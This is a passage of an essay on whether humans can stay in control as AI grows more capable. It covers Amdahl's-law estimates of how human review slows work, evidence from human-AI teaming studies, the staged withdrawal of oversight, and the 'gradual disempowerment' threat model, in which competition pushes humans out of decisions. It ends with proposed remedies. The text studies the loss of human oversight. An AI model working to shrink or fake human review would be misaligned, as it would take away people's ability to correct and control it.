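Kurzweil, who supports merging, accepted much of this. The physicist Stephen Hawking had suggested connecting brains to computers so that AI would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. In *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001), Kurzweil called such a link desirable and inevitable, but thought it would keep pace with AI only "for a couple of additional decades", until about the middle of this century. After that, the biological part of a hybrid brain would be "pretty trivial". This didn't trouble him, because he sees machine intelligence as descended from human intelligence. On this forecast, people would not stay in control, though his view may comfort those who care about what comes after humanity.

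The human part could do a small share of the processing and still have a large share of the control. The captain of a container ship supplies almost none of the energy that moves it, but she still chooses the port. She is at risk of losing that role only if the ship would do better without her.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, makes this central to his argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. He says a hybrid can last only if both parts contribute something. Once he is no longer smarter or more creative than the AI, he becomes a "biological bottleneck", and the system removes him "either explicitly or implicitly". The people who run the system have reason enough to remove him even if the AI has no motive of its own.

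Fridman replied that the human part might remain, as the appendix has. That would be small comfort, because the human part could remain without having real control. Instead of openly abolishing human approval, a company could keep an approver and give her ten seconds per case. She would still have a job, but her control would be nominal.

### How much a reviewer slows things down

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as the rest of the job allows. His rule is:

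speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the original time that can be speeded up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes.

Suppose a task used to take nine hours of work and one hour of human review. AI now does the work 100 times faster, in 5.4 minutes, so the review takes up 92% of the total time. An even faster AI could save at most another 5.4 minutes, while dropping the review would make the task 12 times faster.

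If a brain link doubled the reviewer's speed, the total would fall to 0.59 hours, but a rival with no reviewer would still be 6.6 times faster. To cut the rival's lead to a factor of two, she would have to work 11 times faster than she does now, or 111 times faster if the AI then became ten times faster.

| What the person reviews | Average time per task | Speed advantage of a rival with no review |
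|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1.09 hours | 12.1 times |
| Every task, at double speed | 0.59 hours | 6.6 times |
| One task in ten, chosen at random | 0.19 hours | 2.1 times |

Checking a sample therefore relieves the pressure far more than the link does, though nine tasks in ten then go out unseen.

The example exaggerates the pressure in many businesses. A law firm seldom loses a client because a contract arrived an hour later. It could also hire about 11 reviewers for each AI and finish as many contracts a day as its rival. Wages would then matter more than the delay, and the firm would keep the reviewers if they saved more than they cost. In share trading or air defence, extra reviewers wouldn't help, because each decision would still come an hour late.

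### Chess teams

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each player could consult a computer. For some years, a player with a computer was stronger than either alone. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with computers.

*Cyborg Periods*, an online post from the ACS research group, describes three periods that many fields may go through. In the first, people are better than AI. In the second, a team of both is better than either alone, and in the third, the human contribution is "negligible to negative". The post puts chess and go in the third period.

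The evidence from chess is weaker than people usually assume. A commenter cited claims that human-computer teams still beat programs in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. Someone replied that these rested partly on a 2016 interview, and that a team would now probably gain more from buying extra computing power than from its human member. Most of these games end in draws, so a small human contribution would be hard to detect.

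A person who can copy the computer's move can still make a team worse, because she has to know when to copy it. One of the comments describes a hypothetical human whose advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases. If nobody can tell which cases make up the other 0.1%, the team does better to ignore her. A skilled person's overrides became harmful for the same reason once her advisor was accurate enough.

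The comments also contain a suggested practical test for whether the field has entered the third period. It has if a team that cared only about results would always spend its next dollar on more computing rather than more human work.

### What experiments find

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

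That shortfall was 0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would score below about 59% of the better partner's solo results.

The average conceals opposite results. When people were better than the AI, combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54. One team of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks:

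| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the human made the final decision. A website that wanted to remove fake hotel reviews would have done better to leave that decision to the AI. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

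The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among set options. They gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images, but that figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong. But the pattern matches that of the 2024 study, which used almost entirely different papers.

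Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. This favours mergers in which people set goals and machines do the work over mergers in which both answer the same question. But the finding is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The experiments may also underestimate people because most gave them no feedback to learn from. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 study and found only ten in which participants were told whether their answers were right. Combinations did slightly better than the better partner alone with this feedback (0.12) and slightly worse without it (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained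 its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

This is more encouraging for the teams than for the people in them, because some of the improvement may come from people deciding less. In three studies with detailed records, participants who had useful signals learned to go along with an AI that was better than they were.

Doctors show a similar pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those using ordinary reference tools scored 75% on diagnostic cases. Clinicians working with an AI scored 85% when it gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of clinicians working with it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that doctors with AI did not always beat AI alone.

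These scores are averages on questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence of whether a person would prevent a rare disaster. People and machines can fail in different ways. According to an article in The Conversation, changing a picture by less than 1% can make an image-recognition program see a bicycle where there is none, a trick that might not fool a human guard. But a company that removed its human guards could do well for years before anyone tried the trick, and by then its more careful rivals might have closed.

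### Planned withdrawal

The human role can also shrink by design. A state might allow an AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit and loosen the oversight in stages. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician would review the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, a physician would check a weekly sample.

The physician can stop a bad prescription in the first stage but can only correct it in the second. In the third, physicians check only a minority of patients. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, one in 200 gets the wrong treatment, and the physician checks 50. The chance that the sample includes at least one mistake is 22% in one week and 92% over ten weeks. The physician would probably learn that the AI had a recurring fault, but would miss most of the patients it affected.

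This could be a reasonable exchange for acne, as long as the AI could choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The physicians would gather evidence before they stepped back. They would keep control through a policy, much as a commander can by using a weapon only in situations where she understands it.

The scheme would face a harder test if the sample revealed a serious fault, because the state would then need to restore full review at a clinic that had set its prices assuming it would need few physicians. Each scheme of this kind that went well would also make full review harder to defend elsewhere.

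### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the bottleneck argument from single companies to whole societies. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to those that don't, and governments to face the same pressure from rival states.

They worry most about what happens afterwards. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, they argue, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't run without human labour. About 60% of the United States' GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did their work, this leverage would disappear. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

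Competition could push the human part out without anyone planning it, even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked. Companies that expect to automate a job stop training people for it, which makes the automation more necessary. Government payments could support people who lose their jobs, but those people would then depend on the government and have less influence over it.

Merging with AI would not protect people from losing influence over the economy. A woman merged with a perfectly obedient AI could decide everything about her own work and still have no say in an economy run mostly by companies without people.

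The argument has drawn little published criticism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines it together with a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who lost their jobs would have a strong reason to interrupt the progress, and at first they would still have votes and savings to use against it.

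Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that AI companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, and that countries that held back would fall behind. They describe plausible mechanisms but don't estimate how fast any of them works, so it is unclear whether a political reaction would come in time. Tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, as they suggest, would help to find out. They also wrote that AI operates in a regulatory vacuum compared with human workers. The EU's AI Act, with its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, is one attempt to fill it.

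### What could keep people in

*Laws that require a human decision* would take away the advantage of dropping the review, but companies could still gain one by rushing it. In the ten-hour example, a company whose reviewers took five minutes would finish six times faster than an honest competitor whose reviewers took an hour, and both could show an inspector a signature.

To be effective, such a law has to require tests of whether reviewers catch bad proposals, for instance by planting some among the real ones, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. It also has to cover foreign companies that sell in the same market. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value is lost because of a restriction, the harder companies will try to get round it. They suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, which would help pay the reviewers' wages but wouldn't shorten the delay.

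Liability gives companies their own reason to keep a human reviewer. Suppose a review costs $100, the AI makes a $10,000 mistake in 4% of cases, and the reviewer catches half of these. Each review saves $200 on average, so a company that pays for its mistakes will keep the reviewer. If customers bear three-quarters of the loss, the review saves the company only $50, and it will drop the reviewer. The incentive therefore works only if courts make companies pay for most of the harm they cause.

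Even that works only while the reviewer is useful. If the AI's error rate fell to 1%, the review would save a company that bore the entire loss $50. If she began to add more errors than she removed, as people did with the hotel reviews, liability would give the company a reason to remove her.

*Customers who want people* have kept human chess alive. Programs play far better than the world champion, but spectators prefer to watch people compete, and tournaments ban computer help. A patient, by contrast, mostly wants to get well. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he had thought being in the room was the only value he offered as a university teacher, and was puzzled that online courses were growing while in-person classes shrank.

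This preference protects human control only if customers want a person to make the decision, rather than just a friendly doctor to read out the AI's diagnosis, and can tell the difference. They also need money to pay for it, which most people get by working.

Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat an economist's warning about British horses, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924. The horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage was too low to cover their feed. Unlike horses, people can vote for means of support other than wages, as long as their votes still count.

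The assumption that the human part can't grow might be wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy think an artificial extension with the brain's basic architecture might gradually integrate with the brain, so that the person stayed roughly human and kept her values. A competitor would then have no separate human part to cut out.

*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares brain interfaces with organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue. In Kitamura's model, an interface reaches a limit because the person's consent still has to pass through her original brain. Added tissue can keep growing, but it puts her identity at risk.

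Living tissue would also be slow. In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that electronic circuits were 100 million times as fast as the brain's, so a competitive extension would probably have to be electronic. It would have to improve as fast as AI that is free to take any form, without changing what the person cares about. Nobody has built such an extension, and competition might favour people who accepted parts less like the brain, much as it might favour the emulated workers who agreed to be copied.

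*Collective limits on speed* would reduce the reward for removing people. If no loan refusal or benefit cut could take effect in less than an hour, the company in the ten-hour example would take 1.09 hours with its reviewer and one hour without her. Its rival's advantage would fall from 12-fold to 9%. The rival would still save a reviewer's wages, so the limit would work best combined with liability.

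Stock markets already have something similar. Rapid automated trading contributed to the crash of May 2010, and American exchanges then began to pause trading in individual shares whose prices moved too far too quickly. The pauses work because trading in a share stops on every exchange at once.

No authority can halt all countries the way an exchange can halt all its traders. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence as mostly stopgaps, because the countries that give machines the most power might end up with the strongest economies. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that countries have struggled to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change, and that AI is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. They still favour regulation, since international rules have worked for many other technologies.

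A limit would be hardest to keep between armies, because a few seconds can decide a battle and neither side can easily inspect the other's software. Courts and hospitals could enforce one more easily, because they can refuse to act on a decision made without the required wait, wherever the AI runs.
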